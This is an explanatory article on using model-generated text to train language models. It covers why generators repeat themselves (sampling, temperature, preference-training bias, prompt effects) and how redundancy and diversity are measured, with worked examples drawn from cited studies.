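# Training language models on model-generated text: redundancy, diversity loss and generalisation

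## Synthetic text and its use as training data

Synthetic text is text that one language model produces and developers use to train another. The first model is called the generator and the second the student model. Developers use synthetic text when human writing is scarce, expensive to label or poorly suited to the task.

A developer who has few labelled film reviews can use a language model to write more, then train a program on them to sort reviews into positive and negative. In *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?*, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. Their prompt asked for "20 different movie reviews with positive sentiments", none longer than 20 words. Such prompts produced 3,000 reviews in four minutes for 91 cents. The researchers estimated that human labelling of the same number would have cost $221 to $300. In *Less is More*, Tavakkol,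 Springer and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 reviews from the same corpus, half positive and half negative. They warn that generators tend to produce slight variants of the typical opinion and neglect mixed or unusual ones. One GPT-3 review praised "Great performances, an incredible soundtrack, and a captivating plot". If hundreds of others differ from it by an adjective or two, the 5,000 reviews contain far less information than 5,000 distinct reviews would. How far synthetic text can replace human writing depends on how much such repetition harms a model trained on it and how much of that harm developers can undo.

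### Sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, describes how a model generates text. The model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A further step converts the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder picks one token, which is added to the text before the process repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible sequences of 20 tokens, roughly the length of a short review. Nearly all of them are gibberish that the model is extremely unlikely to produce, so the variety of a synthetic corpus depends on the shape of the probability distribution and hardly at all on the number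 of possible texts.

The decoder can always take the most probable token, in which case the same prompt gives essentially the same text each time. Or it can sample, that is, draw a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. If the model gives token *x* the probability Q(*x*), then at temperature *t*, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines it, the decoder draws from

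Q<sub>t</sub>(*x*) = Q(*x*)<sup>1/t</sup> / Σ<sub>y</sub> Q(*y*)<sup>1/t</sup>

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after the words "The plot is" only three tokens are in play, "captivating" with probability 0.6, "clever" with 0.3 and "baffling" with 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these figures alone. At 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the reviews grow more alike. At 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

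Raising the temperature can reduce repetition, but *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it changes only how widely the decoder explores the model's knowledge, not the knowledge itself. A high temperature makes both apt rare words and nonsensical ones more likely. Many decoders therefore cut off the least likely tokens, either by keeping only the *k* most probable (top-k sampling) or by keeping the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold (top-p sampling). Both methods also remove some of the unusual wordings that a varied corpus needs.

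Some recent commercial models no longer let users change the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted an error message stating that the model accepts only the default value of 1. According to *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a page of Nette's software documentation and a secondary source here, the newest Claude models also reject the setting and Gemini silently ignores it.

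### The stages of training and what synthetic text does in them

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, a language model starts from scratch and learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus. This stage supplies most of its knowledge and general command of language and takes most of the computing power, as the K2 Team explain in *K2-Horizon* (2026), their report on six open language models. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. For instance, Tavakkol and colleagues gave BERT, a text-classifying model with 108 million parameters, a new final layer for the labels "positive" and "negative" and trained it on reviews. Post-training turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. It usually includes fine-tuning on model answers and reinforcement learning, in which the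 model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training favours behaviour that scores well.

These stages have become less distinct. The K2 Team rewrote millions of question-and-answer conversations as plain text and added them to its pretraining data. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company PleIAs and several universities, drops the separate stages and trains small models on a single synthetic corpus.

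Synthetic text has three main uses. The oldest is to provide labelled examples for training a small classifier, as with the film reviews. Ding and colleagues used it this way because GPT-3 was too large and costly to run in many products, whereas BERT was cheap to run. They used GPT-3 once, to write the training examples for BERT.

Developers also use synthetic text to teach a general model to follow users' instructions, by training it on pairs of instructions and answers. For one such dataset, the K2 Team combined a writing task, such as a professional email, with one to five requirements, such as a word limit or a required keyword. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the answers, and a program removed any that failed a requirement, leaving 8.6 million examples.

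Pretraining is the largest use of synthetic text by volume. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a generator rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, lists of frequently asked questions or mathematical word problems. The student model is not being trained for a single task, so the corpus has to cover as much of human writing as possible. A narrow pretraining corpus can limit everything that developers later build on the model, whereas a narrow corpus of film reviews damages only the classifier trained on it.

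### How much of the text the model writes

A language model can help make training data without writing any of the text. Ding and colleagues also tried this with GPT-3, giving it sentences from real reviews and asking only for labels. The Russian technology company Yandex used the same approach on a larger scale. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), its report, describes how a large model labelled several hundred thousand web documents and the team trained smaller classifiers on those labels to pick out pages rich in facts. Such labelling can skew which documents are chosen, but it does not add the model's phrasing to them.

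In rephrasing, a generator rewords content that a person supplied. Yandex's report illustrates this with a two-sentence passage on the founding of Saint Petersburg in 1703. In one version, a riverboat guide tells the story to tourists. Another is a mock chronicle in which "Tsar Peter" commands that a new city be built. The range of topics in a rephrased corpus comes from its human sources, though the wording may still drift towards the generator's usual phrasing.

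When a model writes from a prompt alone, as for most of the film reviews, it supplies both the content and the wording. Many corpora fall between this and rephrasing. The K2 Team had a model invent programming exercises, but gave it a randomly chosen algorithm and 20 to 30 lines of real code as inspiration for each one. In *It's All Training*, models write questions, reasoning and answers about passages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The paper calls the result fully synthetic, although the facts come from pages that people wrote. "Synthetic" covers corpora with very different amounts of human material, so a result for one kind may not hold for another.

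### Overfitting, generalisation and the human-written baseline

A student model generalises if it does well on examples it did not see in training. It overfits if it learns quirks of the training set instead of the task. If most of the positive synthetic reviews mention a captivating plot, a classifier can score almost perfectly on them by detecting that phrase, but fail on "a feast for the eyes", a review in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST2), a standard collection of human-written film reviews. Tavakkol and colleagues identify this as the danger of over-represented expressions. Reviews held back from the synthetic corpus would share its stock phrases and inflate the student's score, so both their experiments and those of Ding and colleagues use SST2 for testing.

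Test scores for models trained on synthetic text are usually compared with a human-written baseline, which is the same student model trained on text by people and tested in the same way. Ding and colleagues' classifier reached an accuracy of 88.5% when trained on 3,000 human-written and human-labelled reviews, and 73.8% when trained on 3,000 reviews written by GPT-3. When GPT-3 only labelled the human-written sentences, accuracy was 87.8%. Its labelling therefore lowered accuracy by less than a point, and most of the gap probably comes from the generated reviews themselves. Repetition is one possible cause, but Ding and colleagues also point to short, uninformative fragments that GPT-3 produced in imitation of the examples in its prompt.

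The size of the gap depends on how the comparison is made. The classifier reached 93.5% when trained on all 67,349 human-labelled examples in the full SST2 training set. Synthetic text can also do better than human-labelled text at a similar cost, even when it does worse at equal size. On a harder task, deciding which of 64 relations links two names in a sentence, Ding and colleagues measured F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed answers against false ones. A student model trained on 12,800 synthetic sentences scored 67.7, against 34.2 for one trained on the 704 human-labelled sentences that similar money would buy. A student trained on 12,800 human-labelled sentences scored 85.0.

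The baseline for pretraining is a twin model that differs only in its training data. *It's All Training* includes two such twins, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Neither gave valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the researchers fine-tuned it, so even a careful comparison needs some adjustment to be fair.

### Error, repetition and recursive loss

Criticism of synthetic data often conflates faults that have different causes and need different fixes. The most obvious fault is error, such as a negative review labelled "positive" or a false date. Yandex's team found a subtler case in question-and-answer pairs from a search system. A Russian question about crows could refer to the number of eggs, the incubation period or the season, but the paired answer gave only the number. A model trained on such pairs then gave the number of eggs when the question was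 about time.

How much an error matters depends on how the text is used. The K2 Team leave most of their synthetic pretraining text unchecked, arguing that each token provides its own small training signal. A long solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and the few bad ones act as ordinary noise. This is reasonable for long documents, but not for a film review, where the label is the entire training signal.

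Repetition can make a corpus worse for training even when every example is correct. When the K2 Team had GPT-OSS-120B write programming exercises, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!". That phrase was harmless and easy to remove, but other repeated patterns can cause errors. Yandex's synthetic answers about people's ages always included the date of birth, and also the date of death if the person had died. After training on these answers, the model was easily misled. When shown one example that gave Pushkin's year of birth, it answered questions about the ages of other dead writers with years of birth. Yandex's report gives only a handful of such cases and no overall rate, but the fault came from the answers' shared format rather than from any false statement in them.

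Fixing one of these faults can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. The K2 Team expect that checking answers strictly would discard useful text and reduce diversity. Selecting for variety, meanwhile, does not screen out mistakes. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) makes this point about fine-tuning, where two synthetic examples with equally informative questions can push a student model in different directions because their answers differ.

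When each new model learns from the output of earlier ones, the rare kinds of text disappear first. Researchers call this process model collapse, and it takes several rounds of training. *It's All Training* lists it as a risk separate from unverified errors. It also differs from repetition, because a generator can fill a corpus with near-copies in a single round.

### From GPT-3 to trillion-token corpora

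In 2021 Shuohang Wang and colleagues proposed using GPT-3 as a cheap way to label text, and in late 2022 Ding and colleagues extended the idea in experiments where the model also wrote the examples. Synthetic text was used for pretraining in 2023 with Phi-1.5, a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained mainly on synthetic textbooks. Cosmopedia openly reproduced this approach in 2024, while later Phi models again included selected web pages. Also in 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues popularised rephrasing web text, and by 2025 the Nemotron-CC team had rephrased two trillion tokens for its corpus.

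Synthetic corpora were larger still in 2026. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report that over eight trillion tokens of synthetic data were made for their models, most of it rephrased web text. In November the K2 Team reported about ten trillion. Repetition is a problem at this scale, as it was with the film reviews. The K2 Team write that a model repeatedly given the same request for a programming exercise tends to produce similar exercises, and they name diversity as the main constraint on their data design.

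## Why a language model repeats itself across samples

Developers often build a synthetic corpus by sending a model the same prompt, or a few variants of it, thousands of times. The model cannot see its earlier outputs unless the developer includes them in the prompt, so it has no way to avoid repeating them. Some repetition would occur even if the model's probabilities matched human writing exactly. Repetition increases when the probability is concentrated on fewer texts, and both training and prompting can concentrate it further.

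### Independent draws

Probability theorists know this as the occupancy problem, the subject of the survey *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*. Balls fall independently into boxes, and each ball has a fixed probability p<sub>i</sub> of landing in box i. As *On the variance of the number of occupied boxes* points out, the number of boxes with at least one ball is the number of distinct values among n independent samples. Let each box stand for one complete message. A single draw misses message i with probability 1 − p<sub>i</sub>, and n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the message turns up at least once, and adding up those chances gives the expected number of distinct messages:

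E[distinct messages in n draws] = Σ<sub>i</sub> [1 − (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>]

Suppose a generator can write 100 common messages, each with probability 0.005, and 100,000 rare ones, each with probability 0.000005. Each group then has half the total probability. In 5,000 draws, all 100 common messages appear about 25 times each, along with about 2,470 of the rare ones, which gives about 2,570 distinct messages. Another 5,000 draws bring the total to about 4,980. About half of the 10,000 draws produce the same 100 messages, while about 95% of the rare messages never appear.

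A lower temperature makes repetition much worse. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7, about 1.43, and rescales the results to add up to one. A common message that was 1,000 times as probable as a rare one becomes about 19,300 times as probable. The common messages now have about 95% of the probability, and 5,000 draws give only about 350 distinct messages, while 10,000 draws give about 590.

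The earlier example is a simplification because it applies the power to whole messages, while temperature acts on tokens. Suppose half of all reviews open with "Great" and continue in only one way, while the other half open with "Odd" and continue in ten equally likely ways. Squaring the probabilities of whole reviews raises the share of the "Great" review from 50% to 91%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of tokens instead, and this changes nothing because every choice is between equally likely tokens. The figures in the earlier example therefore illustrate how strongly sharpening can act, but they do not predict the effect of a particular temperature.

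Asking for several texts in one call makes them less independent, since the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. In *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), datasets generated twenty samples per call had 22 to 28% lower similarity between samples than datasets generated one sample per call. But independent draws repeat heavily only when the distribution favours a few texts. If all 100,100 messages in the example were equally likely, 5,000 independent draws would give about 4,880 distinct ones.

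### Raters' preference for familiar text

A base model has been through pretraining but not post-training. Much of post-training uses preference data, in which raters have compared two answers to the same prompt and marked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model.

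Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the raters themselves are a source of repetition. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will favour the more conventional of two equally good answers, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They use the base model's probability for an answer, π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x), as a measure of how typical answer y is for prompt x, and write the reward as

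r(x, y) = r<sub>true</sub>(x, y) + α log π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) + ε(x)

where r<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real quality, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. RLHF looks for the distribution with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty has weight β. This problem has a known exact solution:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

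Now substitute the biased reward. The noise term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The bias term becomes exp((α/β) log π<sub>ref</sub>), which is π<sub>ref</sub> raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the π<sub>ref</sub> already there gives

π\*(y|x) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x)<sup>γ</sup> exp(r<sub>true</sub>(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is constant, and the trained model's distribution is the base model's raised to the power γ. Any positive bias makes γ greater than one. This is the same operation as in the worked example, and here it does apply to whole messages. The power of 1.43 corresponds to α/β = 0.43, so a bias a little under half the penalty weight would cut the number of distinct messages in 5,000 draws from about 2,570 to about 350. For example, thousands of different positive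 film reviews would serve a developer equally well, so the bias favours the more typical ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. In four other preference datasets, raters chose the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

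GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of those four datasets, so replacing people with a model may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that model judges seem to favour their own writing because they favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. In the paper's own experiments, post-training made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed how strongly the model favoured predictable writing when judging.

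The estimates of α can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of L tokens, their estimate implies a power of 1 + α/(βL). If α is 0.57 and β is, for illustration, 0.1, the power is about 1.29 for a 20-token review and 1.01 for a 500-token story. In the worked example, a power of 1.29 would leave about 710 distinct messages. Long answers differ more in total probability than short ones, so even a power close to one can have an effect. Still, the HelpSteer result is much stronger evidence for the direction of the bias than for how much of the repetition it causes.

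### Losses before preference training

Zhang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that typicality bias explains only part of the loss of diversity. They sampled poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and scored their diversity using embeddings, which are vectors that point in similar directions for similar texts. The score is 100% minus the average similarity between poems. It was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the drop therefore came before the model had trained on any preference pairs.

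*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of diversity during the training of three versions of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. All three start from the same base model. Think was trained to reason at length before answering, Instruct was trained to answer directly, and RL-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model. The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and compared their embeddings. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

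| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model but used a wider range of sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data largely determines where diversity is lost. The versions differ in more than the breadth of their data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth alone. But it suggests that fine-tuning a generator on synthetic text from only two models can make it repeat itself more when it writes a corpus.

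This may also explain why researchers disagree about which training stage causes the repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, the sampled answers to 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all had the same meaning.

A base model's outputs vary partly because they are wrong in different ways, so losing some of that variety does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 38% of the drop in variety remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. In story writing, the Think and Instruct models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, even though their stories resembled one another far more. This similarity is easy to miss because the wording can still vary.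 Think's stories scored higher than the base model's on variety of wording (0.80 against 0.23) but lower on variety of meaning (0.20 against 0.54).

The chat format may add to the effect. Assistants receive each request wrapped in a template that marks who is speaking. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that these markers considerably narrow a model's responses to open-ended requests, even at a high temperature. Whatever its causes, the repetition affects topics as well as phrasing. In *BARE* (2025), 500 newsgroup posts from a post-trained Llama model covered 14 of 20 topics, while posts from its base version covered 19.

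### Why a higher temperature does not undo the sharpening

If post-training only raised the base distribution to a power γ, a developer could reverse it by raising the resulting probabilities to the power 1/γ. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why trying to do this with a high temperature works poorly.

One reason a model repeats itself is the shape of its output distribution. Models put most of the probability on a few acceptable tokens and spread the rest over a very long tail, where acceptable and nonsensical tokens are mixed together. When asked to name a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". Raising the temperature takes probability away from such common answers, but much of it goes to nonsensical tokens.

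The other reason is that the model doesn't rank all acceptable tokens above unacceptable ones. Top-k and top-p sampling discard improbable tokens, which works well only if the acceptable ones rank highest. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether they do by going down the ranked list of next tokens in a story by Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, as far as rank 80,000. For each token, they let the model finish the text and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Acceptable tokens appeared far down the list, among unacceptable ones, so any cut-off either keeps unacceptable tokens or discards acceptable ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

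These losses multiply over the length of a text. If a cut-off keeps 90% of the acceptable continuations at each of 20 tokens, the model can still generate only 12% of the acceptable 20-token reviews. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that if a cut-off keeps nearly all outputs valid, the share of valid texts the model can still generate shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that force a trade-off between keeping outputs valid and keeping all valid continuations.

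### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose to get round the sharpening by changing the prompt. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers and a probability for each, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. They reason that a sharpened model gives the most typical response to any prompt. For "tell me a joke" that is one particular joke, but for a request for a distribution it is a spread of jokes. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its figures came close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a large public training corpus, whereas direct requests kept producing California and Texas.

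On the poems from Tulu 3, verbalized sampling kept the diversity score at around 30% after DPO, compared with 10.8% for direct requests. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on synthetic training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions, a third model solved them, and three small student models trained on the results. Training on the repetitive questions from direct requests lowered the students' average accuracy on three maths tests from 32.8% to 30.6%. Accuracy was 34.3% after training on questions requested in plain lists of five, and 36.1% with verbalized sampling, or 37.5% when the request continued over several turns. The comparison did not include questions written by people, so it does not show how much of the gap to human-written data the method closes.

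Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers at once. When people rated pairs of jokes for variety on a scale from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. For stories, though, plain lists scored only 2.76, against 2.74 for direct requests and 3.06 for verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for every possible answer to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked plainly and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%. When a model writes a list, it has the earlier answers in its context, so independent calls explain these results at least as well as typicality bias does.

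### The pull of the prompt

Prompts also narrow the output by drawing it towards their own content. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, named this effect semantic leakage and measured it in 13 models. For example, telling a model that someone likes yellow makes it more likely to describe that person as a school bus driver, although the two are unrelated.

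*Guilt by Association* (2026) tested whether irrelevant details influence a model's answers because the model reasonably treats a person's tastes as a clue to the rest of their life. It used 246 prompts, each in three versions. In one version, the detail belonged to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is...", and the answers still leaned towards it. Instructions do not reliably prevent this. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a secret in the prompt influenced unrelated creative writing even when the model was told to hide it. The paper also cites a finding that larger models leak more.

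Every text in a synthetic corpus may come from the same prompt, so any word in that prompt can skew thousands of texts in the same direction, whereas the effect matters little in a single answer. A prompt for film reviews that happens to mention a soundtrack is likely to produce a corpus in which too many reviews discuss the soundtrack.

Examples in the prompt also make outputs more repetitive, although developers include them to show the model variety. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Training Example Generators* (2023) studied synthetic examples of fallacious arguments. When the prompt contained two or five human-written examples, the outputs tended to copy the form of just one of them. Prompts with a single example produced texts that were less like the example and more useful for training. Such copying also occurs without post-training. In *BARE*, the base model was less varied than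 the post-trained one in only one task, where it had repeated phrases from the examples in its prompt.

A model's tendency to copy from its prompt explains why corpora made for different purposes lack variety in different ways. But it explains little of the repetition that follows a short request like "write a story", which contains almost nothing to copy.

### A gap before any post-training

The output of base models is already somewhat less varied than their training data. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared three base models of around a billion parameters (OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo) with the public corpora they were trained on. They took 20,000 short passages from each corpus, gave the model the first three tokens of each, and compared its next two tokens with those in the original.

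Their measure is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the continuation that remains once the opening is known. Written with the probabilities of opening x and continuation y, it is

H(Y|X) = −Σ<sub>x,y</sub> P(x, y) log P(y|x)

A corpus usually contains only one continuation of a given opening, too few to estimate P(y|x) directly. Wu and Farnia therefore used embeddings to measure the variety of the opening-continuation pairs, then subtracted the variety of the openings alone. They report the exponential of the result, which they interpret as an effective number of distinguishable continuations.

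| Source of the continuation | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Top-p sampling, threshold 0.9 | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Most probable token each time | 219 | 176 | 179 |

When the decoder samples from all tokens, it doesn't sharpen the model's distribution, yet the models still scored 8 to 12% below their training data. The gap persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters and in longer passages. It shrank when the model was given a longer opening. For 64-token continuations by GPT-Neo, it fell from about 11% with an 8-token opening to 5% with a 32-token one.

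These scores are useful for comparison but not as literal counts. A decoder that always takes the most probable token produces only one continuation for each opening, but OLMo still scored 219 under that rule. The measure groups similar openings, so some of the variety it records comes from differences between the openings.

The model's probabilities must themselves be too concentrated, because sampling from all tokens produces each sequence with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), an early report on training with synthetic textbooks, explains the repetition by saying that language models "tend to follow the most probable or common paths", but this does not account for the gap.

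Ordinary estimation error could make a model's samples repeat more often than human text does. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, analyse the chance that two independent draws match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose two words are equally likely in human text, so that two draws match half the time. A model trained on a limited sample might estimate 60% and 40%, or the reverse, and either way its draws match 52% of the time. Random errors of this kind always add repetition on average. Systematic errors can reduce it, such as when a model spreads its probability too evenly, so the theory does not imply that a model must repeat itself too much.

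Skobelev and colleagues found that language models can be more or less repetitive than people. They had four small post-trained models answer survey questions. For three of them, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people. (In the worked example, sharpening to the power 1.43 raises the chance of a match 3.6 times.) On programming problems, the similarity between two solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, so some models were more varied than people. Fine-tuning on more human answers moved both the more repetitive and the more varied models towards the human level. Repetition is therefore common in language models but avoidable, although the remedy in this case was more of the human-written data that synthetic text is supposed to replace.

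### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Fiction shows most clearly how far the narrowing can go and how hard it is to trace. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from small models made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI. They sent each model five variations on "write a story", 1,000 times each. At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51% of them, "keeper" in 48% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of the stories by Claude Haiku 4.5 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

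The most common name is Elias in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's, but all four models use largely the same characters and places. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, so human fiction does not explain why the name is so common.

OLMo's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the repetition. The 11 words were rare in the pretraining data. A classifier found 78,958 stories in the post-training data, and 3,053 of them, just under 4%, contained at least one of the words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO preference pairs and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. Hamilton and Mimno think that all current models probably trained on similar preference data, but this is an inference for the three commercial models, whose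 training data is not public.

Even in OLMo's case, the frequency of "Elara" in the post-training stories does not explain how often the model writes it. The name occurs 108 times per million words in those stories and about 6,600 times per million in the stories OLMo writes, some 60 times as often, so some process must have amplified a small part of the data.

Typicality bias favours text that the base model already considers probable. It could still explain these names, which are scarce in the base model's training data, because sharpening raises the share of individually probable texts even when their type is uncommon. Suppose that a few nearly identical lighthouse stories together held 4% of the probability, and that each was 1,000 times as probable as any single story of another kind. Raising each story's probability to the power of 1.75 and rescaling would increase the lighthouse stories'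 share to 88%. Nobody has shown that the base model's probabilities are distributed this way.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest a different mechanism. Many of the other stories in the post-training data are fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contain adult material. Training a model to avoid both could make the lighthouse keeper one of the few safe subjects left. Hamilton and Mimno leave testing this to future work.

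## How redundancy is measured and how much has been found

Hamilton and Mimno could measure repetition by counting lighthouses because so many of the stories used the same word. Usually it is harder. Two texts can repeat each other in wording, in meaning or in layout, and every measure in use picks up some of these and misses others. Researchers also have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as near-duplicates. Four invented film reviews, each six words long, show how much depends on these choices:

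- A: Great performances and a captivating plot
- B: Great performances and a clever plot
- C: Superb acting in a gripping story
- D: The jokes fall flat within minutes

B changes one word of A, and C gives A's opinion in different words. Most readers would probably find two opinions in the set.

### Overlap in wording

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a corpus divided by the total number. The reviews contain 24 words, 18 of them different, so the score for single words is 0.75. They contain 20 pairs of neighbouring words, 17 of them different, so the score for pairs is 0.85. Review C is a paraphrase, but it adds five new words and five new pairs, so it counts as almost entirely new.

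This score also falls as a corpus grows, because new words become rarer. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) avoids this by averaging the share of different words in a sliding window, often of 50 words, over the whole corpus. But it can't detect copies that are too far apart to fall in the same window. If a corpus repeated one 50-word text a million times, every window would hold the same 50 words, and the corpus would score the same as the single text.

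ROUGE-L compares two texts at a time. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the average length of the two texts. A and B share "great performances and a" and "plot", five words out of six, so they score 0.83. A and C share only "a" and score 0.17. Word order matters a lot. "A captivating plot and great performances" has the same words as A in a different order, and scores only 0.5 against it.

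Self-BLEU, as *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) defines it, scores each text against all the others and averages the results. Each text's BLEU score is the geometric mean of the shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the other texts. A and B each score 0.54. C and D score zero because neither shares a two-word sequence with another review. Self-BLEU for the set is therefore 0.27. Comparing every text with every other is slow, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) estimated that scores of this kind would take 48 to 800 hours to compute for about 50,000 instructions.

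That paper recommends compression as a fast alternative. The method joins all the texts into one file, compresses it with gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. Because gzip replaces repeated strings with short pointers to earlier copies, a higher ratio means more repetition. The ratio agrees closely with most of the slower n-gram scores. But gzip looks back only 32 kilobytes, about 5,000 words of English, so it misses identical texts that are further apart. Papers also differ on whether a higher or lower ratio means more repetition. *SPA* (2026), which compares ways of rewriting articles to teach a model new facts, uses a lower ratio to indicate more repetition.

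Longer texts look more repetitive on most of these measures. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, news articles averaging 452 words had a compression ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of each article, averaging 76 words in total, had a ratio of 2.37. *SPA* controls for length by discarding texts of fewer than 100 words and cutting the rest to 100.

### Similarity in meaning

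To catch paraphrases, researchers compare embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosines in the table are invented, because each embedding model gives different values, but a typical model would put A and C close together.

| Pair | ROUGE-L | Cosine (illustrative) |
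|---|---|---|
| A and B (one word changed) | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| A and C (paraphrase) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| B and C | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| D and any other | 0 | 0.30 |

Embedding similarity can also overstate redundancy. Two texts may have a high cosine similarity because they share a subject, even if they make different points about it, and differences in length or layout barely affect the output of most embedding models.

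Clustering methods sort the embeddings into groups. The usual algorithm, k-means, places k centres and assigns each text to the nearest one. Inertia, the sum of the squared distances from the texts to their nearest centres, is small when the texts are bunched together. The result depends on the researcher's choice of k and on what the embeddings capture. Some work on pretraining corpora uses a language model to group the texts instead.

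### Effective numbers

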